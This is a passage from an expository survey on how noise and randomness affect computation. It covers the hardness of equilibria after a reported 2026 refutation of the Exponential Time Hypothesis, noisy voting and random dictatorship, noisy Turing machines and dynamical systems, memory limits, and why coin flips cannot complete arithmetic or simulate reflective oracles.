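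Other results about games used stronger assumptions related to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn) for some constant c above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that runs in time about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), up to a constant factor in the exponent, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation with a deterministic algorithm, so refuting the hypothesis does not require randomness.

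The assumption behind the smoothed results is unaffected, because it only excludes polynomial-time algorithms and the new running time is far above any polynomial. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (November 2026) still derives its hardness result from the hardness of computing approximate Nash equilibria.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, under which solving End of a Line with circuits of size n takes time 2^n, ignoring powers of log n in the exponent. He showed that this implies finding an equilibrium to within some constant error takes about n^(log n) time, which matches the running time of the known algorithm.

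One can write an End of a Line problem as a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to n, so the new algorithm speeds it up. But it divides the exponent by less than log n, and Rubinstein's assumption allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. The algorithm therefore doesn't contradict the assumption as he stated it, although a version without that allowance would now be false. The assumption has lost some support, since Rubinstein defended it partly by analogy with the hypothesis for 3-SAT. His other reason was that methods that only query the circuits, without examining how they work, provably need exponential time, and this is still true.

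Another result, about finding approximate equilibria with high total payoffs, also assumed the original hypothesis. Its proof shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would solve SAT in about 2^(√n) time, which the new algorithms do not approach. The result therefore needs only the weaker assumption that SAT cannot be solved that fast, which is still open. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) suggests replacing the original hypothesis with a general assumption of this kind, that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c).

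Boodaghians and colleagues' result requires a weaker assumption about the hardness of End of a Line than Rubinstein's does. If the problem took only 2^(√n) time, for example, their result would still imply that finding smoothed equilibria takes time exponential in some power of n. Rubinstein's would imply nothing, because his translation of the problem into a game already takes about that long.

None of this changes what computers can do now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

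### Noisy voters and random dictators

A group can have inconsistent preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and whichever candidate wins, a majority would have preferred another.

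Lirong Xia examined whether such cycles are fragile in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020). An adversary chooses each voter's distribution over rankings from a permitted set of distributions, and the votes are then drawn independently. If no average of permitted distributions produces a cycle, even one that includes ties, cycles become exponentially rare as the number of voters grows. Otherwise, the adversary can keep their probability from shrinking to zero.

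For example, suppose every permitted distribution gives a voter a 60 percent chance of each of three preferences: A over B, B over C, and A over C. With 1,001 voters, the chance of a cycle is below one in a hundred million. Now suppose the adversary assigns each voter one of the three rankings in the original cycle. The voter follows that ranking with probability 0.5 and each of the other five with probability 0.1. If the adversary assigns each of the three rankings to a third of the voters, about 57 percent prefer A to B, 57 percent prefer B to C, and 57 percent prefer C to A. The noise has reduced the majorities from 67 percent, but a large electorate is still almost certain to have a cycle. The adversary relies on averaging, as in the hard games.

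Worst cases that depend on ties are more fragile. If two candidates get 50 votes each, no deterministic rule can pick a winner while treating all voters alike and both candidates alike. An adversary who controls the votes can always produce a tie when the number of voters is even. If each of 100 voters tosses a fair coin instead, the chance of a tie is about 8 percent, and with 10,000 voters it is about 0.8 percent. Xia proves a general version for more candidates, in which the conflict between treating voters equally and treating candidates equally becomes unlikely under suitable noise but remains possible for some numbers of voters.

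Randomness can also come from the voting rule itself. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three candidates can win, every deterministic rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking. Random dictatorship avoids both problems by drawing one ballot at random and electing that voter's favourite, so a false ballot can only hurt the person who casts it.

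Gibbard showed in 1977 that this solution is almost the only one. Suppose a voting rule based on rankings and chance never rewards lying, whatever the voters' utilities, and never elects a candidate when everyone prefers another. With at least three candidates, the rule must be a random dictatorship, though some voters may be more likely to be selected than others. Without the second condition, a rule may also draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them, which can elect one of the two even when everyone prefers a third.

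This lottery has serious drawbacks. If half the voters rank the candidates A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A, the compromise candidate C never wins. A candidate whom 99 percent of voters put first still has a 1 percent chance of losing. Unlike the coin in Matching Pennies, the lottery would give no voter a reason to lie even if everyone knew in advance who would be chosen, since the chosen voter would want to be honest and nobody else's ballot would matter. Secrecy is needed only so that the other voters have a chance of deciding the election when they vote.

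## Noisy machines and noisy worlds: when long-run behaviour becomes computable

Smoothed analysis deals with problems that a program can solve given enough time. Noise can also affect problems that no program can solve, such as deciding whether a machine will ever stop. These problems also arise in physical systems that can encode a machine, and even very simple systems can do so.

### A computer made of two numbers

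A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and replacing one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it does next. Suppose the only symbols are 1 and 2. We can write the symbols from the head rightwards as the decimal digits of a number x, and those to its left, nearest first, as the decimal digits of y. If x = 0.1211… and y = 0.21…, the head is reading a 1. To replace it with a 2 and move right, the system multiplies x by ten and drops the leading 1, which gives 0.211…. It also changes y to (y + 2)/10, which is 0.221….

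If we also add a different whole number to x for each internal state, the machine's full configuration becomes a point in a bounded part of the plane. Each step moves the point by a linear formula that depends only on which region it is in. Around 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that maps of this kind can run a universal machine, which can execute any program. So no program can decide, for every starting point, whether it will ever enter the region that stands for halting.

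The encoding needs unlimited precision. Two tapes that differ only in the 20th cell to the right give values of x that differ by 10^(−20). Each move to the right multiplies this difference by ten, until it reaches the first decimal and affects what the machine does. If a random error of up to 10^(−6) disturbs both numbers at every step, the map multiplies that error by ten as well, so after about six moves the error determines the digit that the head reads. The machine can then no longer use anything it stored more than about six cells away. Reducing the error to 10^(−12) extends this range to only about twelve cells.

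### Noise that shrinks to nothing

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, found that many researchers were only partly right to suspect that undecidability in such systems comes solely from this kind of fragility and never occurs in "real" systems. In their model, every symbol more than n cells from the head may change in any way before each step, with no probabilities assigned to these changes. The disturbed machine accepts an input if at least one sequence of changes leads it to accept.

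For any fixed n, a program can work out which inputs the disturbed machine accepts, because only the internal state and the 2n + 1 symbols around the head matter. With ten internal states, three possible symbols and n = 5, there are 10 × 3^11 (about 1.8 million) situations to check.

Asarin and Bouajjani then define acceptance under infinitesimal noise as acceptance for every n, however large. A program can always confirm a "no" by finding an n for which the machine does not accept, but it cannot always confirm a "yes". To prove the latter, they take any machine M and assume, without loss of generality, that its head travels arbitrarily far if it never halts. They then build a second machine that imitates M, except that it rejects if M halts and accepts if it ever reads a special symbol that M never writes.

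If M halts after using 1,000 cells, changes more than 1,000 cells away make no difference, and the second machine rejects. If M never halts, noise can place the special symbol beyond any given distance, and the head eventually finds it. The second machine therefore accepts for every n exactly when M runs forever, and no program can decide in general whether a machine runs forever.

So the problem remains undecidable, but infinitesimal noise reverses which answer a program can always confirm. Without noise, a program can confirm that a machine accepts by waiting, but cannot always confirm that it does not. Problems whose "no" answers a program can always confirm form the class Π⁰₁, and Asarin and Bouajjani prove that every problem in this class translates into one about a disturbed machine.

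If infinitesimal noise does not change which inputs a machine accepts, a program can confirm both acceptance and non-acceptance, so it is decidable whether the machine accepts a given input. The same results hold for maps like the one on x and y, and for some hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as a thermostat does.

Asarin and Collins, in *Noisy Turing Machines*, study random noise instead. At each step, every symbol on the tape changes with probability ε, independently of the others, but noise never changes the internal state. For any fixed rational ε above 0, a program can compute the probability of acceptance as accurately as we like. If some sequence of symbols under the head would make the machine halt, noise will eventually produce one. If no sequence would, the machine can never halt from that state, and the program can detect this. A long enough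 simulation therefore accounts for almost all the probability. But we may learn nothing from this about the original machine, because a machine that would run forever without noise may be certain to halt with it.

As ε approaches 0, noisy machines become more powerful than ordinary ones. Asarin and Collins use the noise as a clock. A second head moves along a blank tape until it finds a symbol written by noise, which takes about 1/√ε steps. Meanwhile, the machine runs a program on three copies of its tape and corrects errors by majority vote. It outputs "halts" if the program stops before the clock does, and "never halts" otherwise. As ε shrinks, the clock runs longer, and the probability of a correct output approaches 1.

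In this way, noisy machines can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions whose answers are limit-computable, including the halting problem. As usual with limit-computability, nobody can tell in general whether less noise would change the answer. For example, if a program halts after a trillion steps, the noise must be below about 10^(−24) before the machine is likely to detect that it halts.

### Long-run statistics

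Weather forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday, but they can say how likely various temperatures are on the first of September next year. Mathematicians describe such long-run behaviour with an invariant measure, a probability distribution over a system's states that stays the same from one step to the next. Suppose the probability of sun is 0.9 after a sunny day and 0.5 after a rainy day. If a day is sunny with probability s, the next is sunny with probability 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s). This equals s when s = 5/6, so the invariant measure gives sun a probability of 5/6.

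An invariant measure is ergodic if it is not a mixture of other invariant measures. For example, a system with two separate regions, each of which it can never leave once inside, has at least one ergodic measure for each region. Chaos alone need not make these measures hard to calculate, but for some computable one-dimensional systems no program can calculate any invariant measure.

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2013), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, prove that noise can make a system's long-run behaviour computable. They assume a computable map on a closed and bounded set in finite-dimensional space. After each step, noise moves the state to a point chosen uniformly at random from those within distance ε. Every ergodic measure is then computable for all but countably many values of ε.

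The noise helps because it spreads out each ergodic measure. On a circle of length 1 with ε = 0.01, each covers at least 0.02 of the circle. Different ergodic measures cover separate parts, so there are at most 50. A program can divide the circle into smaller and smaller pieces until it has separated these parts, then find the measure in each by ruling out distributions that are not invariant. The excluded values of ε are those at which the number of ergodic measures changes.

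Two further theorems bound the computation time. If there is only one invariant measure and a program can calculate the map in polynomial time, then computing the measure to within α takes time polynomial in 1/α, so each extra decimal place multiplies the time by a constant. If the noise is normally distributed and the map satisfies a somewhat stronger condition, the time is polynomial in the number of decimal places, once the desired precision is finer than the noise. At that scale, the measure is as smooth as the noise, so a program can describe each small piece of it with a short formula.

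These bounds treat the system and the size of the noise, ε, as fixed, which can hide an enormous running time. With normally distributed noise, the known bound on how long the system takes to settle down is roughly e^(1/ε²) steps, or about 10^43 for ε = 0.1.

The theorems also answer a different question from the original one. They give the fraction of time a noisy system spends in the region that stands for halting, but this may depend mostly on where the noise moves the point. They don't establish what the undisturbed system would have done or what a particular noisy run will do, and noise usually makes a single run harder to predict.

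### Memory as the limit

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2015), in *Space-Bounded Church-Turing Thesis and Computational Tractability of Closed Systems*, explain these results in terms of memory. They define a system's memory as the most information, in bits, that its state at one moment can carry to the next. If the state is a number between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε, the memory is about log₂(1/ε), or 10 bits when ε is a thousandth. Braverman, in *Dynamics and computation*, adds that a state made up of d such numbers has about d times as much memory.

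According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can perform any computation that a physical device can complete in finite time. Under the space-bounded version, a system with s bits of memory can compute only what a Turing machine could compute with memory polynomial in s, even if the system runs forever. This is a postulate about physics, so it has no proof, but Braverman and colleagues prove one important case. They assume normally distributed noise of size ε, a bounded system with a fixed number of dimensions, and a smooth map that a program can calculate with very little memory. A program can then find the invariant measure to n binary places using memory polynomial in log(1/ε) and log n, though it may take a very long time. No method can use much less memory in general, because a system with noise of size ε can itself run computations that need about log₂(1/ε) bits.

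Halting is decidable for an ordinary computer even without noise. A deterministic machine with S bits of memory has 2^S possible states, so it either halts within 2^S steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. Running it for 2^S steps would therefore settle the question in principle, but for a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, 2^S has about 19 billion digits. Noise makes a bounded continuous system resemble such a machine, so its long-run behaviour becomes computable in principle, though the calculation may still be infeasible in practice.

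The argument fails if the system has room for unlimited memory. *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems* (Graça and Zhong, 2023) uses a smooth map on unbounded three-dimensional space. It encodes each configuration of a universal machine as a point with whole-number coordinates, so different configurations are at least 1 apart. If a point is within 1/4 of one configuration's point, the map sends it even closer to the next configuration's point. No program can calculate which starting points eventually reach the halting configuration, and this remains true if the map changes slightly. But Graça and Zhong prove that the corresponding sets of starting points are computable for systems in a bounded part of the plane whose overall pattern of motion survives small changes.

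### Correcting errors faster than they occur

Unlimited memory can also come from many small parts, even if each is unreliable. If three copies of a circuit each fail with probability 0.01, a majority vote among them is wrong with probability 0.0003, assuming the voting circuit never fails. Real voting circuits do fail, so errors have to be corrected throughout the computation. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) describes John von Neumann's 1956 solution, in which the number of copies of each part grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size.

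A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells that repeatedly update their states based on their neighbours' states. Under a rule that Andrei Toom studied, each cell of a two-dimensional grid adopts the majority state among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Suppose a 10-by-10 block of cells is wrong. The cell in its north-eastern corner has two correct neighbours, so it is corrected first, followed by the cells next to it. If no new errors occur, the whole block is correct after 19 steps. In 1988 Peter Gács and John Reif used this rule to build a three-dimensional grid that can carry out any computation reliably, provided the error rate per cell is low enough.

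A single row of cells is much harder to protect, because large blocks of errors eventually appear by chance and the cells cannot surround them. In 1986, Gács showed that a noisy one-dimensional automaton can still retain information about its starting state, which many researchers had believed impossible. He used an infinite hierarchy of automata that simulate one another, which *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) calls "an extremely intricate construction". *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) achieves something similar for a machine with one head and one tape, where noise can corrupt each action of the head but doesn't alter the rest of the tape.

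All of this is compatible with the memory thesis, because an infinite grid has infinite memory. Finite noisy automata always lose their stored information eventually, as *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* notes, although a large one may take extremely long to do so. On an infinite fault-tolerant grid, noise does not make long-run behaviour computable. Suppose such a grid runs a program and permanently displays "halted" in one cell once the program stops. The long-run probability of seeing "halted" there is near 1 if the program halts and near 0 if it doesn't, so no program can calculate this probability in every case.

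The long-run outcome can depend on the noise rate in a non-computable way. In *Undecidable quantum storage*, Douglas and Mghirbi (2026) construct a noisy quantum circuit on a ring that stores one quantum bit. They assign each input n of a universal machine its own separate range of noise rates. If the machine runs forever on n, larger rings store the bit for longer at every noise rate in that range. If it halts, the bit is lost after a time that does not depend on the size of the ring.

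The local effects of the noise determine which input the circuit simulates, and the circuit never receives the noise rate itself. If the simulation halts, it triggers erasure. In some higher-dimensional versions, the circuit compares how often noise affects rows of different lengths. If noise refreshes each cell with probability 1 in 1,000, it affects about 3 percent of 31-cell rows and 12 percent of 127-cell rows. The result holds throughout each range, so the noise doesn't have to be set exactly. But the noise rates are extremely low. In the six-dimensional version, the relevant noise events have a probability of at most about 10^(−578,792) per site and round.

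*Characterization of the set of zero-noise limits measures of perturbed cellular automata* (Marsan and Sablik, 2024) shows that long-run statistics can also become non-computable as the noise approaches zero. In these automata, noise occasionally creates a symbol that starts a new computation, which continues until a more recent one replaces it. Less noise gives each computation more time, as with the clock of Asarin and Collins. As the noise decreases, the long-run statistics can therefore fail to settle on one distribution.

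### Which smooth systems can compute

The theorems of Braverman and his colleagues assume noise of the same size everywhere. Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, use a weaker condition. Their maps have no noise, but the starting point can contain some error. Each configuration of a Turing machine corresponds to a region rather than a single point, and the map must send every point of that region into the region for the next configuration. Some regions may be far smaller than others. The procedures that translate between configurations and points must be simple, since otherwise they could do the computing themselves.

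Cotler and Rezchikov construct a smooth, invertible map of a disc that runs a universal machine in this sense. They also prove that a map cannot do so if it preserves area, or any similar measure of size with a finite total. A universal machine can count upwards forever, which requires an endless series of separate regions, with the map sending each region into the next. If the map preserves area, no region can be smaller than the one before it, so if the first covers 1 percent of the disc, at most 100 can fit. Earlier researchers built area-preserving maps that run a universal machine, but those maps work only if the starting point is exactly right.

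Many strongly chaotic systems cannot run a universal machine robustly either. Cotler and Rezchikov prove this for Axiom A systems, which include every smooth invertible map on a bounded space whose overall pattern of motion survives all small changes. The long-run motion of such a system splits into finitely many pieces, but a universal machine can have any number of separate endless loops, and each loop would need its own piece. For such maps on an interval, under further conditions on the encoding, a machine that starts from a configuration of length n either halts within about D^(2^n) steps or never halts, where D is a constant. A program can therefore decide whether the machine halts by simulating it up to this bound, which is about 10^308 steps when D = 2 and n = 10.

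Cotler and Rezchikov conjecture that typical smooth maps cannot run a universal machine robustly. Their universal disc is consistent with the theorems on noise because it contains infinitely many separate regions, so most must be tiny, and noise of any fixed size would move points out of them. They defend the weaker standard by noting that every physical computer is in effect a finite machine, yet we learn more about what it computes by ignoring its finiteness.

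### Predicting a world that contains computers

An agent that lives among computers usually wants to know what they will do soon, and long-run statistics may not help with that. Suppose an error-corrected bit of memory flips by accident about once in a million years. Its invariant measure gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, but tomorrow the bit will almost certainly have the value it has today. Similarly, the long-run statistics of a world full of reliable computers mostly describe what happens after errors have erased the current computations. To predict tomorrow's output, the agent still has to run the program or use the program's structure to find the output faster.

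Memory is another limit, because the general method for calculating a system's long-run statistics may need more memory than the system itself has. An agent can therefore use the method to study something much simpler than itself, such as a pendulum in a draughty room, but not the whole world that contains the agent.

Equally powerful agents also remain unable to predict each other with certainty, because an agent with enough memory to run its predictor can do the opposite of what was predicted, as the program D did. Accidental hardware errors make little difference. In Matching Pennies, a player whose choice flips by accident once in a trillion rounds loses to a good predictor almost as reliably as one who never makes an error. The player still has to toss a coin deliberately to win half the rounds.

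## Where random bits add nothing: noncomputability and incompleteness

Noise made the long-run behaviour of some systems computable by erasing the information they were computing with. Giving a reliable machine a coin, by contrast, does not let it compute any fixed target that an ordinary program cannot. In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved that if a machine with a fair coin prints a particular infinite sequence of digits with positive probability, however small, then some machine without a coin prints it too.

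### Removing the coin

Suppose a machine prints the sequence A with a probability of one in a million. Whether it succeeds may depend on an endless series of coin tosses. But we can cover all the successful series with a list of finite openings, such as "heads, tails, tails", whose total probability is only slightly higher, say 1.1 in a million. The successful series account for more than 90 percent of that total, so after at least one of these openings, the machine succeeds more than 90 percent of the time.

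An ordinary program with that opening built in can compute A. To find the hundredth digit of A, the program simulates the machine on every possible continuation of the opening, a few more tosses at a time, and stops when continuations with a combined probability of more than one half have printed the same hundredth digit. This eventually happens, and the digit is correct, because more than 90 percent of the continuations print the right digit and fewer than 10 percent can print a wrong one.

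The proof shows that a suitable opening exists, but not how to find it. The program may also be extremely slow, since 100 tosses have 2^100 possible outcomes. A coin can therefore still save time, which is the subject of the P versus BPP question, but it doesn't let machines print any new sequences. For example, let the nth digit be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. No program can print this sequence, so a machine with a coin prints it with probability zero.

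The target has to be a particular sequence. A machine that prints its coin tosses will almost certainly print a sequence that no program can print, but it prints a different one each time. The coin's bias must also be a number that a program can calculate. If the binary digits of the bias recorded which programs halt, a machine could work out those digits by tossing the coin enough times. About four million tosses would usually be enough for the first ten digits.

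### Completing arithmetic

Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list further axioms that keep it consistent and settle every sentence. A consistent completion does exist. We could go through all sentences in order and accept each one unless it contradicts what we have already accepted, but no program can always recognize such contradictions. (A logical inductor avoids the choice by giving open sentences intermediate probabilities.)

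The 1956 theorem does not settle whether a machine with a coin could complete a theory that no deterministic program can, because the machine might produce a different completion on each run. There are many completions, since either an undecided sentence or its negation can be added to the theory. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes an artificial theory that no program can complete, although a program can list pairs of axioms such that picking one from each pair at random completes the theory with probability 99 percent.

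For example, a theory could describe an endless row of coins using only basic statements of the form "coin n shows heads". Its axioms rule out every finite opening sequence that can be printed by a program more than seven bits shorter than the sequence, in a language where programs mark their own end. Every endless row that a program can print eventually violates these axioms, but a row of random fair coin flips has less than a 1 percent chance of doing so.

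The same difference occurs with tilings. Some finite sets of coloured square tiles can cover the plane with matching edges, but only in patterns that no program can produce. Levin points out that a person with dice could still lay some of these sets, though not all, contrary to the usual view that nobody could lay any of them.

In 1972 Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that a machine flipping random coins has probability zero of producing a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic.

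The proof is easier to follow if we replace completions with guesses. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* discusses a task, named by Scott Aaronson, in which we are given a program that returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever, and must guess 0 or 1. The guess must match whatever the program returns, but either guess is acceptable if the program runs forever.

A completion of arithmetic provides such guesses. For each program, it contains either "this program returns 1" or the negation, and arithmetic proves the correct one whenever the program halts. Conversely, consistent guesses let us complete arithmetic one sentence at a time. For each sentence, we take a program that searches for a proof of the sentence or of its negation from the axioms accepted so far, and returns 1 if it finds the former and 0 if it finds the latter. We add the sentence to the axioms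 if the guess is that the program returns 1, and add its negation otherwise.

Levin proves a stronger result than Jockusch and Soare's, bounding how well a machine can do on questions of limited length. In a simplified version of the proof, let G be a guessing program that can flip coins, and let P be a program that takes an n-bit input. G must guess what P returns on each of the 2^n inputs. P has access to its own code and G's.

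1. On the first input, P simulates G on all possible coin tosses and considers those for which G makes all 2^n guesses. As soon as the tosses that lead G to guess 0 on this input have a total probability above 2^(−n), P returns 1. If the tosses that lead to a guess of 1 reach this level first, P returns 0.
2. On each later input, P first works out its own earlier answers, then does the same with only those tosses for which G has been right so far.
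3. Each answer makes G wrong on tosses with a total probability of more than 2^(−n). This cannot happen 2^n times, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. So P must get stuck on some input and run forever.
4. On that input, the remaining tosses that lead to a guess of 0 have a probability of at most 2^(−n), and so do those that lead to a guess of 1.

G therefore guesses consistently on all the inputs with probability at most 2 · 2^(−n). This bound is about two in a million for n = 20 and approaches zero as n grows. No machine can guess consistently about all programs with positive probability, so none can complete arithmetic with positive probability.

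A simple method comes close to this bound. Given all the programs of n bits, a machine can guess how many of them halt, run them in parallel until that many have halted, and answer 0 for the rest. If the guessed number is right, every answer is right, and there are only 2^n + 1 numbers to choose from.

Levin also mentions another way to prove Jockusch and Soare's theorem. Frank Stephan showed in 2006 that if a program can compute a completion of arithmetic from a random sequence of tosses, then some program can also decide halting from the same sequence. By the 1956 theorem, sequences from which a program can decide halting have probability zero.

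### Why a coin cannot simulate a reflective oracle

This has a consequence for reflective oracles, derived here from the theorem on guessing and the definition of these oracles rather than taken from a published proof.

Suppose we ask a reflective oracle whether a deterministic program returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If the program returns 0 or 1, the oracle's answer must match that output. If the program runs forever, Kusum's definition allows either answer, and either is an acceptable guess. So if we ask this question once about every deterministic program, the answers are consistent guesses with probability 1.

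Suppose a program with an ordinary coin could simulate the oracle, giving each answer with the right probability. It would then guess consistently about every program with probability 1, but we have just seen that no program can do this with positive probability. So a coin is not enough to simulate any reflective oracle, even if every question uses the threshold 1/2. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that no program can calculate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities. The argument from guessing also rules out a simulator that has only a small chance of getting all the definite answers right.

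Coins cannot replace the oracle, even though its answers in Matching Pennies look exactly like coin tosses. Producing a random answer to a tied query is easy, but recognizing ties and answering every other query correctly is hard. The limit-computable oracle does not avoid this difficulty, because its current answers may still be wrong.

Programs that flip coins fail at consistent guessing, even though it is strictly easier than deciding halting. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* shows that no single program can decide halting correctly with every consistent guesser it might be given.

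### Sources that are neither programs nor coins

Gödel did not think his theorem limited mathematicians. In a 1961 text quoted by Levin, he wrote that new axioms become evident from the meaning of the basic notions, in a way a machine cannot imitate. Theorems about programs, even those using random bits, do not rule this out, so Levin looks for an obstacle that applies to any method.

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The mutual information of two strings is the number of bits we save by describing them together instead of separately. Two files that contain the same 1,000 random bits have about 1,000 bits of mutual information, while two files filled by separate coin tosses have about zero. Levin had shown in earlier work that computation and coin tossing, alone or together, cannot increase a string's information about a fixed target except by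 luck, and the chance of gaining k bits that way is about 2^(−k).

Levin's main theorem is that there is a specific sequence ρ such that anything that guesses consistently on all n-bit questions must contain nearly n bits of information about the beginning of ρ. One such sequence is the binary digits of the probability that a program written by coin tosses will halt. Levin compares ρ to a password, because nobody can guess a substantial part of it.

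This is surprising, because Andrei Muchnik had noted that the only sequences we can compute from every completion are those we can compute without one. The guesses contain the information about ρ, but extracting it also requires knowing the complexity of the guesses.

To conclude that nobody can complete arithmetic, Levin needs an assumption about physics, the Independence Postulate. Suppose n bits are enough to define one sequence mathematically, and k bits are enough to locate another in the physical world, for instance by giving an internet address. Under the postulate, the two sequences have less than k + n + c bits of mutual information, where c is a small constant. If it takes 1,000 bits to define ρ and 1,000 bits to give an address, nothing at that address contains much more than 2,000 bits of information about ρ. A source that guessed consistently on all 10,000-bit questions would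 contain almost 10,000 bits of information about ρ, so neither a computer nor a brilliant mathematician at that address could be such a source.

Levin argues that we can explain the complicated processes we observe in terms of simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and that neither kind increases information about a mathematical target. The postulate is unprovable, however. Levin compares it to the principle that one can't generate power from uniform heat, and admits that some elementary, unexplainable source of mathematical information might exist.

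The postulate seems reasonable, but it tells us less about actual mathematics than one might think. A complete list of guesses for all 300-bit questions would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write it down even if the postulate were false. The postulate also allows mathematicians to discover some new axioms, and a single axiom can settle infinitely many sentences. The postulate does rule out a source that could answer every question, which is what Hilbert wanted from a complete set of axioms.

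### Axioms drawn at random

In *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness* (2011), the computer scientist Richard Lipton asks whether random axioms could make arithmetic more powerful. One can toss a coin n times to get a string x, then add the axiom that no program shorter than n − 1,000 bits prints x. There are fewer than 2^(n−1000) such programs, so the axiom is false with probability below 2^(−1000).

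Gregory Chaitin showed that arithmetic cannot prove this axiom if n is large. Suppose arithmetic could prove that a specific string has complexity greater than a billion. We could then write a program that searches through all proofs, finds the first one of this kind and prints the string it is about. Writing the number one billion takes only 30 bits, and the rest of the program is short too. The string would therefore have a short program, and arithmetic would have proved something false.

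Coin flips can produce, with near certainty, a true axiom that arithmetic cannot prove. Gödel's theorem concerns only axioms that a program can list, so it does not exclude this method, despite one reader's objection under the forum post *Attempts to work around Goedel's theorem by using randomness* that you can't trick a theorem by adding randomness.

The method fails for a different reason, which Shen explains with a short argument in *Are Random Axioms Useful?* (2011). Let F be a statement we want to prove, such as the consistency of arithmetic. Suppose we draw a string of 2,000 bits at random and add the axiom that no program shorter than 1,990 bits prints it. We can prove in arithmetic, by counting programs, that this axiom is false for fewer than one in 1,024 such strings.

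Now suppose that the axiom would let us prove F for at least 1 in 1,024 of the possible strings. There are too few short programs for all of these strings to have one. Arithmetic can prove that at least one of them has no short program, though it can't prove which. F follows no matter which one it is, so arithmetic can prove F without any random axiom.

If arithmetic cannot prove F, the chance of drawing an axiom that proves it is below one in 1,024. This small chance is worthless, because it includes all the cases where the axiom is false. Running the short program refutes a false axiom within arithmetic, so adding that axiom to arithmetic creates a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including F.

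In *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) extend the argument to a series of random axioms. At each step, we may take any property that we have proved to hold for most members of a finite set and assume it for a randomly chosen member. If the total risk of a false axiom is at most ε, then any fixed statement that we can prove in this way with probability above ε already has an ordinary proof. We can be almost sure of getting some new theorem, but it will be about the randomly chosen strings.

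Carefully chosen strings would be much more useful. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that if we add every true statement of the form "the complexity of x is greater than n" to arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting theory can prove every true statement of the form "all whole numbers have property P", where a program can check whether a given number has P. These include the statement that arithmetic is consistent and, for each program that never halts, the statement that it never halts.

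Shen explains how knowing the complexities of strings lets us decide which programs halt. If we run all programs in parallel, we find shorter and shorter programs for each string. Once we know the true complexities of all strings up to length n, we can tell when this search has found the shortest program for each. Any program noticeably shorter than n bits that is still running at that point will never halt. If it did, we could use its running time to find all those complexities, and so print a string of complexity n with a program shorter than n bits, which is impossible.

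Adding such an axiom for one well-chosen string of each length is enough to prove all these theorems. But adding them for most strings of every length can still leave the theory weak. The theory's strength depends on which strings are chosen, and coin flips don't tell us which ones to choose.

### Shorter proofs

Random axioms can still make proofs much shorter. Shen's argument turns a random proof into an ordinary one by treating each string that leads to F as a separate case. If the strings have 1,000 bits and 1 percent of them lead to F, there are about 10^299 cases.

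Some random proofs probably become much longer when converted to ordinary proofs. Shen shows that if every random proof had an ordinary counterpart that was only polynomially longer, then NP would equal PSPACE. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Most researchers expect PSPACE to be larger than NP.

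The argument uses logical formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", where each variable is true or false. Checking one directly may require trying exponentially many combinations. A well-known method instead translates the formula into a claim about a polynomial. A long series of operations defines the polynomial, and the prover claims to give its coefficients. To check this claim, we pick a random number r and compare the prover's polynomial with the defined one at r.

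Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points. If we choose r at random from a finite number system with 10^12 elements, the chance that different polynomials agree at r is at most one in ten billion. We can therefore add the axiom "if the two polynomials agree at r, they agree everywhere". We then have to check that they agree at r, which is a simpler claim of the same kind. The proof is complete after a polynomial number of such steps.

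Anyone who accepts the proof takes a tiny risk that one of its axioms is false, but the proof may be only a few pages long when an ordinary one would be too long to write down.

### Are typical programs easier?

All these theorems require a machine to be right about every program, but the difficult programs might be rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, show that they are rare for one common type of Turing machine. Its head starts on the leftmost cell of the tape, and the machine crashes if the head moves off that end.

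Their procedure runs a program with n internal states for at most n steps. If the program halts or crashes before returning to an earlier state, the procedure reports this. Otherwise it gives no answer. As n grows, the share of programs that get an answer approaches 100 percent.

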